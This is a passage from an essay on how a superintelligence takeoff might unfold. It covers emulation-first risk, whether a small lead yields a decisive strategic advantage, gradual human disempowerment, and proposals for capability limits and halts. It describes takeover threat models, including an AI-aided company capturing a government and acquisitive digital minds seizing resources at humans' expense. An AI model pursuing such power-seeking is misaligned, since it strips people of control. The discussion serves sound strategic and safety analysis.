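If emulations came first, somebody could still build superintelligent AI later. Bostrom points out that people would then face two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that the transition to emulations carries 8%. If the later transition to AI still carries a 20% risk, the combined risk is about 26%. Building emulations first is safer only if it lowers the later risk from AI to below about 13%.

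There are reasons to expect a milder second transition. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so new AI would have less of an advantage over them. Very fast emulations would have decades of their own time to oversee a takeoff that lasted only a month. Control is probably also easier when overseers are closer in ability to the minds they oversee. The group that led in emulation might be far enough ahead to develop AI without being rushed.

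Bostrom concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on total risk is unclear. His case for promoting emulation is stronger for people who doubt that ordinary humans can learn to control AI, or who expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time anyway. It is weaker for people who fear the research would produce neuromorphic AI first. Since AI software will probably arrive before emulation, the choice may never come up.

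### Whether a small lead could still be decisive

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a slower takeoff might not prevent one company or country from dominating the rest. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to take over the world, whether or not the leader tries. Kokotajlo suggested that a 30-year technological lead was probably enough during and after the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 3 years, or even 0.3 years, might be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common, and a company might keep one by hoarding its discoveries.

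He later found a mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 30 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals find ten a year, so the company is three years ahead. If everyone starts to find ideas ten times as fast, the rivals catch up on those 30 ideas in under four months.

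| Pace of progress | Lead needed | Lead as he first assumed | Lead that 30 secret ideas give |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 30 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| 10 times as fast | 3 years | 3 years | 3.6 months |
| 100 times as fast | 3.6 months | 3 years | 11 days |

The company would need 300 secret ideas to keep its three-year lead at ten times the pace. Kokotajlo compares this to turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

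A leading project could still gain a decisive advantage by producing most of its own progress. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader's head start stays the same length of time, like that between two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If 90% of new ideas are public, the head start shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff that lasts several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He imagines it taking over a government from within, through AI-aided lobbying and activism, instead of fighting a war.

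His correction is convincing, but conditions have since become more favourable to his original argument. AI companies now use their own models for much of their research and keep many of the results private. If this unpublished research starts to outweigh published research, a gradual takeoff will offer less protection against a single winner.

### Losing influence by degrees

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over this work piece by piece, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI rebels. Losing influence in one area can lead people to lose it in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers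 could spend their profits on changing the laws that protect workers.

Moravec described a similar economy in 1993 and found it attractive. Citizens would vote themselves pensions from taxes on automated companies, much as some Gulf states share their oil wealth. But governments funded by oil can ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need, so the comparison also supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Moravec also expected companies to understand human psychology so well that they would manipulate people "like adults redirecting toddlers". If companies could shape what voters wanted, voting would be a poor check on them.

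This problem is harder to notice when it develops gradually. If AI took over 5% of the remaining human decisions each year, people would still make 77% of them after five years but only 36% after twenty, and no single year would look like a takeover. But people would have enough power to change course for many of those years, which an abrupt takeover would not allow. To use that time, they would have to choose in advance which decisions to keep, since each handover would probably look sensible on its own.

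### A smooth takeoff that still ends badly

Managing the early years well might not be enough for humans to survive in the long run. The LessWrong essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* generously assumes that AI is somewhat nice, that experiments on near-human systems are informative, and that defences stop any system that tries to race ahead. It also assumes that nobody fully solves the problem of making superintelligence safe and that no single authority governs the world. The essay's guess is that most biological humans would then die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years, though it treats 80 as very unrealistic.

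The reasoning is evolutionary. People can copy and modify digital minds, and at least one line of them will try to gather as many resources as it can. Its descendants will inherit that tendency and end up owning more than their neighbours. While the solar system still has unused resources, everyone can grow. Once those resources are taken, the most acquisitive minds will gain at the expense of the rest, including slow and comparatively weak humans. The author compares this with the video game Factorio, in which he tried hard to spare the native creatures but kept finding that he needed their land for his factory.

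How long this takes depends on how much faster the acquisitive minds grow. If one line begins with a millionth as many resources as everyone else and doubles its relative size each year, it catches up in 20 years. If its relative size grows only 10% a year, it needs about 145 years, which leaves far more time to notice and restrain it. The argument also holds only if the others keep failing to cooperate against it. The author agrees that a coalition of superintelligent minds could prevent the outcome, but thinks it would have to form early, because minds that run thousands of times as fast as ours could change beyond recognition within a year.

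He says he is very uncertain and invites counterarguments. One commenter shares most of his worries but still prefers to muddle through, because nobody has a plausible plan for the proposed remedy, an immensely powerful and permanent safeguard, either. Someone watching the first industrial steam engines in 1712 could not have foreseen all their consequences, and a detailed attempt to control them might have made things worse. That is a good reason to distrust detailed plans for the distant future, but it doesn't weaken the evolutionary argument.

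### Choosing the pace

Developers and governments can also try to make a takeoff gradual on purpose. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They say the limits should evolve, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each one (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). They argue that people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safeguards improved and human abilities grew, so human enhancement could eventually justify more capable AI.

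The proposed measure comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wants it to apply across the industry, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. It is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of text before developers train it further. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Companies usually report the logarithm, called the loss:

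loss = log(perplexity)

According to OpenAI figures in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. A small difference in how companies measure loss could therefore hide a large difference in ability.

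Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. He pointed out that each company measures loss on its own private code, so their figures aren't comparable. A limit on this measure would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains models by rewarding good results. Kaplan thinks that approach may be more dangerous. Pachocki's measure would also hardly show the improvement between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Their losses are almost the same, near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

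An outside body could fix the first problem by testing every model on the same secret text. Fixing the second would require testing the finished system, and Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Either would cost little compared with what companies spend on training. The main drawback would be losing time while rivals carried on, as OpenAI says it did in September, when it paused the training and evaluation of its top models. Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which will remain a fair criticism until the companies agree on a number that outsiders can check.

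Kokotajlo and his co-authors propose a longer delay in *AI 2040*, a policy plan he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. Under the plan, the United States and China would be extremely open with each other about AI research, so that neither has to race for fear of what the other is hiding. Openness would also leave fewer secret ideas that could give one side a decisive lead. But it would be much harder to achieve than a shared test, because both governments would have to reveal work they consider vital to their security.

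In the most drastic proposal, Yudkowsky has called for an international halt to advanced AI and suggested using the time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people can work out how to build AI safely. Enhancement by repeated embryo selection would require a halt of at least 30 years, because the children would have to grow up first. Even a halt with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would probably collapse within that time.

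Vinge thought bans were futile, because any advance in automation is so valuable that forbidding it only ensures somebody else gets it first. His argument is weaker while the best models require huge data centres, which inspectors can find. It would be strong again if Byrnes is right that ten chips could train a human-level system in a few weeks.

A halt would also delay advanced technology that might save lives. About 60 million people die each year, and Bostrom acknowledges that people alive now have a personal interest in faster progress because it might save some of them. How much this matters depends on how likely unrestricted AI is to kill everyone, which supporters and opponents of a halt disagree about.

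The halt would have to cover chips as well as software, or a hardware overhang would build up. When the halt ended or collapsed, even a small and careless group could afford an enormous AI workforce, and the takeoff could be far more abrupt than the one the halt had postponed.
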